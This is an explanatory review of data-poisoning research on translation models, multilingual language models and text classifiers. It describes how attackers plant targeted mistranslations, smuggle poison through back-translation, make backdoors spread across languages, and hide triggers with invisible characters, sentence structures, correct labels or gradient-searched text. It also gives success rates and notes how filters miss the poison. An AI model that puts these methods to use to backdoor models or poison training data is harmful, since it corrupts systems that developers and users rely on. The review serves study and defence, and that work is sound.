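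Unlike the small systems, the larger one had thousands of collisions, and it also had about 150 times as much training data. The experiment can't show which difference raised the number of poisoned pairs needed. Later work on language models suggests it was the collisions, because the backdoors of Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents however much trigger-free text surrounded them. Attacking a new politician's name might therefore take few more poisoned pairs in a corpus of 30 million pairs than in one of 200,000, although nobody seems to have tested this on a translator.

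### Poisoning one training stage

Xu and colleagues also attacked pre-training and fine-tuning separately, with IWSLT2016 for pre-training and 361,000 pairs of news commentary for fine-tuning.

Poisoning the pre-training data hardly worked. The experiments used between 2 and 8,192 poison instances of "immigrant" in pre-training and between 2 and 1,024 clean instances in fine-tuning. Averaged over all the amounts of poison, the success rate after fine-tuning never exceeded about 3% and was usually close to zero. Because this average includes runs with only two poison instances, the rate at 8,192 may have been higher, but the attack was not reliable across the range.

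The success rate peaked when the fine-tuning data had eight clean instances. With four or fewer, the translator often failed to produce even the word "immigrant". Xu and colleagues had removed the 823 clean instances in the news commentary, and fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of sentences without the word had made the translator forget both the word and its malicious translation. A few clean instances restored the word and, to a small extent, the malicious translation. With 16 or more, the correct translation predominated. So the phrases most at risk after fine-tuning are those that occur only a few times in the fine-tuning data. Xu and colleagues advise users to add clean instances of any such phrase that matters to them, unless they fully trust the supplier of the pretrained system.

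Forgetting also helps an attacker who can poison the fine-tuning data. Xu and colleagues put up to 8,192 clean instances in the pre-training data and poison instances in the fine-tuning data. For comparison, they trained new translators from scratch on the news commentary with the same clean and poison instances. The attack succeeded more often on the fine-tuned translators. Fine-tuning had largely erased the correct translations learned in pre-training, whereas the from-scratch translators were trained on the clean and poison instances together.

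The same attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time on the published WMT'19 winner when it was fine-tuned on IWSLT2016 with 32 poison instances added. Poisoning the same type of system from scratch took between 2,048 and 4,096 instances to do as well, about a hundred times as many. The thirty million clean pairs used in pre-training gave the translator very little protection against poison in the small fine-tuning set. A developer with limited time for checking data should therefore spend it on the fine-tuning set, which is usually also smaller.

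Wang and colleagues found less difference between training a multilingual translator from scratch on poisoned data and using that data to fine-tune an existing model. When they made the poison by Xu and colleagues' method, replacing one word in a real sentence pair, the success rate on the poisoned language pair was 39.8% from scratch and 39.4% with fine-tuning. Across all their attacks and language pairs, the fine-tuned model was slightly more resistant in most cases. But their fine-tuning set was the entire corpus of almost 99 million sentence pairs, so it contained the trigger's clean instances as well as the poison. In the WMT'19 test, most of the clean instances were in the earlier stage of training. The two results are compatible if the protection comes from clean data in the last stage.

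### Why poisoned classifiers kept their backdoors

Fine-tuning had appeared to offer no such protection for text classifiers. Xu and colleagues discuss work by Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) in which a pretrained model kept its planted behaviour after a user fine-tuned it for classification. This contrast may not mean that backdoors persist only in classifiers.

The attackers had very different access, though. In the classifier work, the attacker could edit the pretrained model's parameters directly and had access to the fine-tuning data. The attacker could therefore calculate parameters that would still carry the backdoor after the user's training, a method called weight poisoning. In the translation experiments, the attacker could only publish text and hope it would be used for training, and so had no way to prepare for the fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues give this as the main reason for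 their weaker result. *Lethe* (2025), a paper about removing backdoors from language models, describes a later weight-poisoning attack that alters a model's first layers to make the backdoor harder to remove by fine-tuning.

Clean fine-tuning is therefore a reasonable precaution when a pretrained translator may have been trained on poisoned text from the web. It gives much less assurance against a malicious supplier, who has the same control over the parameters as the attacker in the classifier experiments. Xu and colleagues didn't test that kind of attacker on a translator.

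### Better learners and the poison

Xu and colleagues also compared an LSTM, a convolutional model and a Transformer, training each on IWSLT2016 with varying amounts of poison and no clean instances of the trigger. The LSTM, the oldest design, processes a sentence one word at a time. The convolutional model processes short windows of neighbouring words, and the Transformer relates every word to every other. Most current translation systems and language models are Transformers.

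| Architecture | Parameters | BLEU | Vulnerability to poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 129 million | 25.2 | Lowest |
| Convolutional | 187 million | 26.9 | Middle |
| Transformer | 61 million | 29.6 | Highest |

The model that translated best was also the easiest to poison, even though it was the smallest. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model that is better at learning translations is also better at learning malicious ones. This is plausible, since training fits the model to both in the same way. But the comparison covers only three architectures, which differ in more than ability. It also doesn't cover collisions, where a better learner might use the context of a sentence to separate clean instances from poison.

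If the explanation is right, progress in translation won't solve the problem and may make it worse. Large language models don't show a simple version of this pattern. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) poisoned 12 open models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability. The attack succeeded 72.9% of the time on the smallest model in its most vulnerable configuration, and 70.8% of the time on a model from the same family with more than four times as many parameters. This doesn't refute Xu and colleagues, because size isn't the same as ability, as the convolutional model shows, but it does mean that a model's size is a poor guide to how easily somebody could poison it.

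### Translators built on large language models

All the translators above use the older encoder–decoder design. Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that poisons the fine-tuning data of a translator built on a large language model, though one may exist. Wang and colleagues excluded such models from their 2024 study, partly because they still translated worse than encoder–decoder systems across many languages and partly because they were expensive to train. The nearest evidence comes from language models fine-tuned for other tasks.

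Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger followed the request. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. One of their tests on that model used the language-switching backdoor, which is about the closest these experiments come to translation.

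Sun and colleagues used no trigger phrase. They chose one type of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and added 10 examples of it to 1,000 examples of other tasks. All 10 responses mentioned something the attacker wanted to promote, such as a particular country. Under the attacker's best settings, 11 of the 12 models then mentioned it in more than 70% of their poems, although the average over all settings was 38.8%. On other tasks, the models mentioned it less than 0.5% of the time on average.

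These results agree with Xu and colleagues that a few dozen examples, or fewer, can be enough to change a model's behavior after fine-tuning. However, neither experiment had translation collisions. Souly and colleagues' clean data never contained the trigger, and Sun and colleagues' contained no examples of the target task. A translation model's fine-tuning set would normally include correct translations of any common phrase, so the figures apply at best to attacks on rare phrases. A mistranslation can also be checked against a correct translation, whereas a poem that mentions Guatemala does not look wrong. It is not yet known whether rare toxins work better on language models, or how many clean instances are needed to protect a phrase.

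It is also unclear whether clean fine-tuning removes poison from a language model as well as it did from the small translators. Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model partway through pre-training, then continued training on clean data only. The backdoor's success rate started near 100% and fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they had only three cases and couldn't explain the pattern. They didn't test whether such backdoors survive the full process that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on that as inconclusive.

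## Targeted mistranslation through back-translation and other languages

An attacker can cause a targeted mistranslation without writing any of the sentence pairs that teach it. If a developer uses back-translation, the attacker can publish text in the target language alone, which the developer's reverse model then turns into training pairs. If a developer trains one translator on many languages, the attacker can poison the data for a language pair that few people check and cause errors in another language pair whose data is untouched. Both routes are less likely to work than poisoning the sentence pairs directly, because the poison has to survive a step the attacker doesn't control.

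### Why inserting a word often fails

In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested back-translation attacks on German-to-English translators. In their example, the attacker wants the translator to render "Albert Einstein" in a German sentence as "reprobate Albert Einstein" in English. The obvious method is to insert "reprobate" before Einstein's name in English sentences about him and publish them where a crawler will find them.

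The trouble is that a competent reverse model translates the insult along with everything else. The developer ends up with a training pair such as

$$\text{der ruchlose Albert Einstein}\;\rightarrow\;\text{reprobate Albert Einstein},$$

which is a faithful translation. The translator learns the English for "ruchlos" from it, and nothing false about Einstein. The attacker needs a different pair:

$$\text{Albert Einstein}\;\rightarrow\;\text{reprobate Albert Einstein}.$$

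Plain insertion has some effect because the probability of each English word depends partly on the English words before it. If enough sentences put "reprobate" next to "Einstein", the combination becomes more probable whatever the German contains. This fits the paper's finding that toxins placed after the name succeeded more often than toxins placed before it. When the toxin comes after the name, the decoder has already produced the name, so the words leading up to the toxin are always the same.

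### How a dropped word helps the attacker

Machine translators sometimes leave out part of a sentence, which researchers call under-translation. Wang and colleagues gave two popular commercial systems a sentence about Einstein with "reprobate" inserted between "winner of the Nobel Prize" and his name. Each system translated it into German, French and Chinese, and five of the six translations left out the insult. The sixth, in French, attached it to the prize, which became a "prix Nobel de réprobation". The researchers suggest that both systems had learned "Nobel Prize" and "Albert Einstein" as set phrases so well that they skipped whatever came between them.

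An omission like this is ideal for the attacker. The developer's own system has made the poison instance, a pair whose English half contains an insult that the German half lacks. Only the name in the German accounts for "reprobate", so training strengthens the link between the name and that word.

Wang and colleagues call this a smuggling attack. Before publishing a sentence, the attacker back-translates it and keeps it only if the German includes Einstein's name and nothing that corresponds to the toxin, according to a dictionary and an automatic word aligner. Most sentences fail this check. With "flat" inserted before "earth", only about 2% passed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 50,000 sentences to collect 1,024. The researchers noticed that an omission depends mostly on the words near the toxin. To avoid such a large search, they took openings that had already passed and had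 a language model write new endings.

### Four triggers on a small system

In their first experiments, Wang and colleagues used about 200,000 sentence pairs from IWSLT2017, a later release of the transcribed talks that Xu and colleagues used, and the same number of English news sentences for back-translation. They added 1,024 poisoned English sentences to the news. The table's second column shows how often the trigger occurred in the clean data, and the third shows the share of plainly inserted sentences that would have passed the smuggling check by chance.

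| Malicious phrase | Clean uses of the trigger | Passed by luck | ASR, insertion | ASR, smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dopey Albert Einstein | 21 | 6.8% | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| madman Van Gogh | 14 | 19.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| wholesome cigarette | 77 | 1.7% | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| flat earth | 342 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 40.1% |

With this much poison, smuggling clearly beat plain insertion only for "flat earth", and it did worse for Einstein. The paper doesn't explain the Einstein result. One possible reason is that sentences built from a few reused openings vary too little for the model to learn the error well.

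"Flat earth" differs from the other phrases in two ways. "Earth" has many more correct translations to compete with the poison, and "flat" is an ordinary word that occurred 195 times in the parallel corpus, while "wholesome" occurred once and "dopey" and "madman" never did. A reverse model trained on that corpus could translate "flat" but would probably turn the others into something unrelated, leaving the English toxin with no proper German counterpart. That would explain how "wholesome cigarette" succeeded more than half the time even though only about 17 of its 1,024 inserted sentences passed the check. If so, plain insertion works mainly when the reverse model translates the toxin badly.

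These success rates also slightly overstate how well the attacks work, because Wang and colleagues count any translation that contains the toxin, whereas Xu and colleagues required the exact malicious phrase. Sentences about the Earth can use "flat" innocently, so the 2.6% for insertion may reflect no effect at all.

Smuggling helped more when attackers had fewer poisoned sentences. With 64, insertion succeeded less than 10% of the time on all four phrases, and on "flat earth" it failed completely while smuggling had some success. The researchers also tried 12 toxins on Einstein, some hostile and some flattering, with 128 inserted sentences each. "Vile" succeeded most often and "dopey" least often, and toxins that the reverse model dropped more often tended to succeed more often.

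### Five million pairs and an unknown reverse model

Plain insertion, which relies on the reverse model mistranslating a word by accident, rarely worked against a larger system. Wang and colleagues trained a translator on 5 million sentence pairs from WMT18 and 5 million English news sentences, and attacked it with the phrase "dopey Albert Einstein". Plain insertion of 1,024 sentences succeeded on one of the 139 test sentences for that name (0.7%). The corpus had more than 700 clean uses of "Einstein", and a reverse model trained on 5 million pairs is also much less likely to garble an unusual word.

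Smuggling had appreciable success with 256 or more sentences. With 1,024 sentences, or 0.02% of the English text, it succeeded 43% of the time even when the developer gave the trusted parallel data eight times its usual weight. The poisoned translator scored 33.5 BLEU and a clean one 33.1, so BLEU would not have exposed the attack. The experiment used the toxin that had done worst on the small system, and a better one might have needed fewer sentences.

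An outsider usually can't use the developer's reverse model for this check, so the researchers also selected sentences with other models and attacked the same translator. The attack was less effective with a weak reverse model trained on IWSLT, but with Google Translate it was nearly as effective as with the developer's own reverse model. Good translators evidently drop words in many of the same places, so keeping the reverse model secret gives little protection. But the attack depends on how often reverse models drop words, and the experiments measured this on systems from 2021 or earlier.

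Wang and colleagues also plotted attention weights for a short sentence about Einstein visiting a laboratory in 1923. These weights indicate how much the decoder draws on each German token as it produces each English one. In the small system with 64 poisoned sentences, and in the large one with 1,024, "dopey" drew heavily on the German tokens for "Albert Einstein", as though it were part of the name's translation. In the small system with 1,024 poisoned sentences, most of the phrase drew instead on punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker, which contain no information about Einstein. The researchers interpret this as memorisation, meaning that once the phrase has begun, the system completes it regardless of the German. This interpretation is consistent with the greater success of toxins placed after the name, but it is based on one sentence, and attention weights alone can't prove what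 caused an output.

Developers of language models now use machine-made text in other ways, and how much poison survives depends on the method. Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned web pages, as some developers do to produce synthetic training data. About two-thirds of the planted false claims survived, but rewriting removed poison that reads less naturally, such as the strings that teach a model to produce gibberish. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) examined text that poisoned models generated from scratch. Less than 0.1% of it contained the poison, even when poison made up 40% of the models' training data, because the attacker can't control which prompts the developer uses. This result doesn't show that back-translation is safe, because back-translation keeps the attacker's own sentence word for word.

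### From Malay and Javanese into English

In a multilingual translator, an attacker can also target one language pair by poisoning the data for another. Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to translate in all 30 directions between English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. They poisoned only the Malay–Javanese data, which had about 430,000 sentence pairs, and then tested translation from Indonesian to English. The Indonesian–English data had 54 million sentence pairs, more than 100 times as many, all of them clean.

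Poison can cross between language pairs because the model uses one set of parameters and one vocabulary of 256,000 tokens for every language. Malay and Indonesian are closely related and spell many words alike. The word "tua" ("old"), for instance, looks the same to the model in either language. The model has to work out what to do with it from the surrounding words and from a tag on each sentence that identifies the language. The paper writes this as a probability

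$$P(t\mid s,c,l),$$

where $s$ is the source token, $t$ its translation, $c$ the context and $l$ the language tag. Training on many poison instances strengthens the link between $s$ and $t$ until the context and the tag matter less. The wrong translation can then appear wherever $s$ does. The toxins were English words even in the Javanese sentences, so an English translation that contained one would not look foreign.

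An experiment with Tamil supports this account. The researchers poisoned Tamil–Javanese data instead, using triggers in Tamil script, which none of the other five languages uses. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on that pair and about 62% of the time from Tamil into English or Indonesian, but never from English into Indonesian. So in these translators, the attack depended on the trigger's written form and didn't carry over to words with the same meaning in other scripts.

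### Three kinds of poison and two filters

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of making the poison. Suppose the attacker wants "teh", the word for tea in both Malay and Indonesian, to become "coffee":

- **Word insertion** adds "teh" at random to an unrelated Malay sentence and "coffee" at a similar place in its Javanese translation. The results are often ungrammatical.
- **Word replacement**, the method of Xu and colleagues, changes the Javanese word for tea to "coffee" in a pair that really is about tea.
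- **Misfiled pairs** are Indonesian sentences about tea with English translations about coffee, which the attacker places in the Malay–Javanese data. Text in the wrong language is common in poor corpora, so such pairs need not look like an attack.

Real examples of a rare trigger are scarce in small languages, so for the second and third methods, the researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo write sentence pairs, which they then altered.

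They then scored the poison with two standard filters, language identification and LASER, which converts sentences in different languages to vectors and scores a pair by how close its vectors are. Each filter dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of all the data, so if it kept more than 80% of the poison, the poison tended to score better than ordinary data.

| Kind of poison | ASR, Malay to Javanese | ASR, Indonesian to English | Left after language identification | Left after LASER |
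|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | 17.7% | 13.8% | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| Word replacement | 39.8% | 13.3% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Misfiled pairs | 27.4% | 19.9% | 50.7% | 99.99% |

The success rates are for models trained from scratch with 1,024 poison instances, averaged over six to eight triggers. Fine-tuning an existing translator on the same data gave similar rates for Indonesian to English, between 13.1% and 16.9%.

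Word replacement got through the filters most easily, probably because GPT-3.5-turbo writes simpler and cleaner sentences than those found on the web. Word insertion, which adds random words, raised the LASER scores of Malay–Javanese pairs but not of Indonesian–English pairs. A plausible reason is that the original Malay–Javanese pairs matched so poorly that a shared foreign word made them look more alike. The LASER filter offers the least protection in languages where the data is hardest to check by hand.

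Misfiled pairs were the most effective attack on the untouched language pair, but they are also the easiest to catch. Language identification removed about half of them, and they lowered the score for Malay to Javanese from 16.0 to 11.2 BLEU. The average over all directions stayed at 20.6, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the drop. The other two methods barely changed any scores. Native speakers rated 50 translations from English into each of Malay and Indonesian. They gave a model poisoned by word insertion almost the same marks for accuracy as a clean one (7.6 against 7.7 out of 10 for Malay, and 7.1 against 7.4 for Indonesian).

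A success rate of 13% to 20% is low for an attacker who wants one particular error, but success varied widely between triggers. In a further test of word insertion with 4,096 poison instances, invented words, which had worked best on the poisoned language pair, succeeded only 10.2% of the time from Indonesian to English. Nouns that exist in Indonesian but not in Malay worked best, at 32.0%, compared with 19.3% for nouns that the two languages share. The Malay data contains no correct translations of the Indonesian-only nouns, so there are fewer translation collisions. When one of these nouns, "katapel" (slingshot), appeared in a sentence about the defeat of Goliath, the poisoned translator rendered it as "snowfall".

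Adding more poisoned data kept raising the success rate on Malay to Javanese but hardly changed it on Indonesian to English. The study's figures are hard to apply to a real service because Malay and Javanese stand in for languages with much less data, and the study covered only six languages, while large multilingual translators handle hundreds.

### Backdoors that cross languages in language models

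The translation evidence on both routes comes from encoder–decoder systems. Researchers have also tested whether backdoors in large language models transfer between languages, but on other tasks, such as refusing requests, naming a brand or labelling text as toxic.

In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on 5,000 instructions with responses in each of 12 languages. They poisoned 20% of the examples in one or two of the languages by adding a trigger sentence, "I like this topic", to the instruction and changing the response. When they poisoned only Portuguese and Vietnamese, the model answered triggered instructions with a fixed line of abuse 71.3% of the time on average across all 12 languages. The rate was above 98% in several unpoisoned languages, including Russian and Chinese.

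The trigger was translated into the language of each test, so the backdoor responded to the sentence's meaning across scripts, which the poison in the Tamil experiment could not do. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but BLOOM had been trained on extensive multilingual text before it was poisoned, and such a model may represent sentences with the same meaning similarly.

Commercial models were even more vulnerable. He and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o on French examples alone, a fifth of them poisoned to make it refuse reasonable requests containing the trigger. It then refused 99.5% of such requests on average across the 12 languages. They also gave it instructions in French and asked for responses in 26 other languages. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time in every language except Yoruba, where the rate was 95.7%. Subtler triggers,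 such as any mention of Obama or any question about sport, also worked almost perfectly.

The test with French instructions is the closest of these to translation, since the input and output are in different languages. But a targeted mistranslation has to change one word and get the rest of the sentence right, while a refusal can ignore the content of the request. As in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, nothing resembled a translation collision. The 20% poisoning rate in the affected language is also far higher than any in the translation experiments.

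Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, found much more variation between models. They fine-tuned three models to judge the toxicity of text in six languages, and poisoned one language at a time so that the models would classify neutral text as toxic if it contained the meaningless string "cf". They report average success rates of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama 3.1 and 13.5% for Aya. These averages include tests in the poisoned language itself, which don't measure transfer between languages. Without those tests, the averages calculated from the paper's results are about 66% for Gemma, 11% for Llama and 1% for Aya.

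He and colleagues had concluded that more capable models are more susceptible to transfer. Aya is a partial counterexample, because it was built for multilingual use and yet the backdoor hardly spread beyond the poisoned language. Transfer also depends on direction. In Gemma, poison in English affected 92.6% of triggered Hindi texts, but poison in Hindi affected only 0.4% of triggered English texts. An attacker who poisoned Hindi because it was checked less carefully, hoping to reach English speakers, would have failed with Gemma.

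A later attempt to repeat the TuBA attack, in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), found no transfer between languages. It tried to make three models with between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters mention McDonald's, and the success rate was 0% in all 24 combinations of model, method, poisoned language and test language. On one Llama model, English poison succeeded at most 1% of the time even in English, so there was hardly any backdoor to transfer. Chinese poison worked considerably better in Chinese, so its failure to transfer is more informative. The survey suggests that small models lack the multilingual ability that transfer requires, which is reasonable, but its experiments also used half the poisoning rate of the original.

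Some attackers would want a backdoor to affect only one language. *BadLingual* (2025) describes an attack in which the language of the input is the trigger, so that, for example, only German speakers get the harmful behaviour.

### How a planted trigger changes the output language

A model called Gaperon gives some idea of why backdoors might cross languages. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training, as *Gaperon* (2025) explains. Three Latin words in an English text make the model continue in French, and another three make it continue in German. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the triggers succeed up to 99% of the time. This behavior is close to translation, but the model continues the text in a new language instead of translating what is already there.

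In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that respond to these triggers. Attention heads are the components of a Transformer that pass information between words. They ran the model on text with a fake trigger, replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. They then repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing English text with text already in French or German.

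For each case they listed the ten heads with the largest effects. If two such lists have $m$ heads in common, their overlap on the paper's measure, the Jaccard index, is

$$J=\frac{m}{20-m}.$$

Across three model sizes, the overlap between the attention heads for the trigger and those for ordinary language was 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six heads out of ten, when chance would give almost none. The French and German triggers also shared heads with each other. The planted behaviour apparently works largely through components that the model already uses to set its output language. If other backdoors also rely on components that serve many languages, it would not be surprising if they spread between languages, but Lasnier and colleagues didn't test for transfer.

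Their evidence is stronger for German than for French. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations much less predictable for the model, but had no significant effect on French ones in the two larger models. They attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default that doesn't depend on those heads.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) adds that the mechanism seems to work only if the model is already competent in the language the trigger switches to. BLOOM fits this pattern, because transfer was weakest overall in German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, which He and colleagues attribute to the absence of these languages from BLOOM's pre-training data. A transferred backdoor may therefore work worst in the languages a model is weakest in, even though training data in those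 languages is often the easiest to poison.

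## Targeted errors in text classifiers

Attacking a text classifier is simpler than attacking a translation model, because the attacker only has to change the output label rather than teach the model to put a wrong phrase into an otherwise good sentence. The attacker usually adds a trigger to some training texts and gives them all the desired label, such as "not spam" or "positive", so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. Hiding the poisoned examples takes more skill, because someone who reads one may notice a strange word, a label that doesn't fit the text, or both.

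### Odd words and invisible characters

The crudest triggers are words or misspellings that rarely appear in clean text. In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of trigger in classifiers that rate reviews from negative to positive. On SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five sentiment labels, a fixed word or sentence worked 100% of the time when poisoned examples amounted to only 2% of the training set's size. The paper's main results, however, come from training with a poisoned copy of every clean example.

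With a fixed trigger, the classifier learns a direct link between that word or sentence and the target label. According to Chen and colleagues, typing errors worked indirectly, because the classifiers replaced any word outside their vocabulary with a single marker for unknown words, and training linked that marker to the target label. Characters that take up no space on screen had the same effect. When the researchers hid them in the last word of a review, the attack succeeded at least 99.3% of the time on all three datasets.

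In a user study, ten people compared 700 clean texts with their poisoned versions and judged whether the meaning had changed. They rated invisible characters best at preserving meaning, because they couldn't see them. But an automatic measure of similarity gave character-level triggers the lowest scores, so software may detect triggers that people miss. The participants judged only meaning, whereas someone checking training data would also see the wrong label, even if the review itself looked ordinary.

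Chen and colleagues also tried to make trigger words fit their context. One method uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. It picks a word whose embedding lies between those of a hidden trigger word and the word a language model would expect at that point. On film reviews with two labels, a word chosen from the halfway point succeeded more than 95% of the time at the start or end of the text. The word the language model expected succeeded only 50.3% of the time, which may mean that there was no backdoor at all, since there were only two labels. Another method replaces a word with a rare near-synonym, which doesn't always preserve the meaning. In one published example, the swap changed "offers" to "denies" in a sentence saying that a film offers a breath of fresh air.

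### Sentence structure and style

A grammatical pattern can also be a trigger. Chen and colleagues changed a sentence in each poisoned review to the future perfect continuous tense, as in "will have been managing". The attack succeeded almost every time on two datasets and 97.3% of the time on the third.

The present perfect would look more natural, but it was a less effective trigger where it was common. The success rate fell by about 10% on the IMDB film reviews, 44% of which contain that tense, and by 0.5% on SST-5, where only 5.3% do. This resembles a translation collision, because clean texts that contain the trigger but have other labels weaken the link between trigger and target label that the model learns from the poisoned examples.

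HiddenKiller, a 2021 attack, uses software to paraphrase a whole text into a fixed sentence structure: a subordinate clause and a comma, followed by a noun phrase and a verb phrase. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) describes this as the least frequent of the twenty most common English sentence structures. It is therefore grammatical, but unusual enough for a model to tell poisoned texts from clean ones. A related attack, StyleBkd, rewrites texts in the style of the Bible or of poetry and succeeds more than 90% of the time, according to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025). In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), a language model writes an extra sentence to suit each text, so the poisoned texts share no fixed phrase. Any sentence from that language model can set off the backdoor.

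A reviewer would find no suspicious word in most of these texts. Some might read stiffly, and a large batch might look oddly alike, but the wrong label would still be the clearest sign of tampering. Structure and style triggers are harder to spot than word triggers, but *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes them as less effective. They also mainly suit attackers who write the input themselves, such as spammers. Other people may set them off by accident, since an ordinary sentence like "When I got home, the parcel had arrived" has the HiddenKiller structure.

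### Poison with correct labels

In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has the right label, so a reviewer who checks the labels finds nothing to correct. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such an attack on language models they fine-tuned to follow written instructions. They wanted the models to give any text that mentioned "James Bond" a favourable label, such as "positive" or "not toxic".

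The obvious approach is to add favourable reviews of James Bond films, but most such reviews teach the model little. A simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word shows why. Let $p$ be the probability that it gives to the label "positive", and let $x_T$ be the number of times the trigger occurs in a text. When the classifier trains on that text with the label "positive", the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight $w_T$ is

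$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\,x_T\,(1-p).$$

Training moves the trigger's weight in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the trigger becomes more positive. The weight changes most when the trigger occurs many times and the classifier wrongly predicts a negative label. If the review is strongly positive, $p$ is already close to 1 and the weight hardly changes.

Wan and colleagues therefore searched for texts with a high score on

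$$\phi(x)=\text{Norm}(\text{count}(x))-\text{Norm}(p(x)),$$

where $\text{count}(x)$ is the number of times the trigger occurs, $p(x)$ comes from a language model of the attacker's own, and Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1. The search tends to find texts that are only just positive, such as one that calls the characters bland but says James Bond saved the film. It also finds texts that somebody has mislabelled, which the researchers removed by hand. A reviewer would see lukewarm reviews that repeat a name rather often.

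With 100 such correctly labelled examples, the models misclassified 55.6% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond, and with 400 they misclassified 77.6%. When the researchers instead used 100 strongly negative texts labelled as positive, the models misclassified 92.8%. The attack therefore still worked with correct labels, though less well. However, the whole training set had only about 5,000 examples, so 100 examples amounted to roughly 2% of it.

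### Ordinary phrases that the poison never mentions

Innocent users will type a trigger like "James Bond" without any prompting from the attacker, but a developer who notices the errors can search the training data for the phrase. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes poisoned training examples that such a search would miss because they contain no part of the trigger.

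Let $D_{\text{adv}}$ be a set of negative sentences that mention the trigger, and let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss for labelling them "positive", which the attacker wants to lower. The inner half of the attacker's two-level problem is the developer's training run on the clean data $D$ and the poison $D_p$. Wallace and colleagues replaced that run with a single training step of size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(D\cup D_p;\theta_t).$$

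The new parameters $\theta_{t+1}$ now depend on the poison through a formula, so the attacker can calculate how changing one poison token would change the loss. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{e_i}L_{\text{adv}}(D_{\text{adv}};\theta_{t+1})=-\eta\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial e_i}\nabla_\theta L(D\cup D_p;\theta_t)\right]^{\top}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(D_{\text{adv}};\theta_{t+1}).$$

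The bracketed term describes how the token affects the training step, and the last factor describes how that step affects the attacker's goal. Effective poisoned examples move the parameters in a direction that also makes the chosen error more likely.

With an image, the attacker could now adjust each pixel slightly. A token has no slightly different version, so the method looks for a whole replacement. It takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding $e'$ of every token in the vocabulary $V$ and prefers the lowest:

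$$\arg\min_{e'\in V}\; e'^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i}L_{\text{adv}}(D_{\text{adv}};\theta_{t+1}).$$

Because this estimate is rough, the method tries each of the 50 best candidates and keeps the one for which the attacker's loss is lowest after the training step.

The search begins with a sentence that contains the trigger and continues until it has replaced every trigger token. The attacker doesn't know the developer's parameters, so Wallace and colleagues calculated the gradients on several clean models with different random starting points and amounts of training. They also averaged over different random batches of training data. They then tested the poison on newly trained models of the same architecture, and a different architecture might have resisted it better.

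They ran the attack on three tasks. The percentages in the table are success rates.

| Task | Training set | Trigger left in the poison | Trigger removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: "James Bond: No Time to Die" becomes positive | 67,439 examples | 100% with 50 examples | 49% with 50 |
| German to English: "iced coffee" becomes "hot coffee" | 160,239 pairs | 100% with more than 30 | Just over 40% with 150 |
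| Text generation: negative text follows "Apple iPhone" | About 50,000 comments | No effect below about 50 | Nearly 20% with 150 |

The sentiment classifier was RoBERTa, a widely used pretrained model, fine-tuned on SST-2, the two-label version of the film-review data. When the poison contained the trigger, 50 examples also gave 100% success for the phrases "Empirical Methods in NLP" and "this talentless actor". Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8%. The 50 examples made up 0.07% of the training data but 0.7% of its complete sentences, because most SST-2 examples are sentence fragments.

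This poison is hard to find with a text search but much easier for a reader to notice. One published example opens with a jumble of unrelated words and ends by calling something a waste of time, but is labeled "positive". The poison for text generation is harder to spot because it has no labels and looks like clumsy criticism of some other product. In one example, the attack had changed "Apple iPhone" to "Microsoft iPad".

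It isn't fully clear how text that never mentions James Bond changes the model's treatment of him. Similarity between the embeddings of the poison examples and those of sentences about James Bond can't be the whole explanation. Wallace and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found that, before poisoning, many poison examples were farther from those sentences than ordinary training examples were.

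### Whether translation is harder to poison

Wallace and colleagues say translation is much harder to poison than the other two tasks. Their untested intuition is that inputs and outputs in translation map almost one-to-one, and this tight coupling is hard to break.

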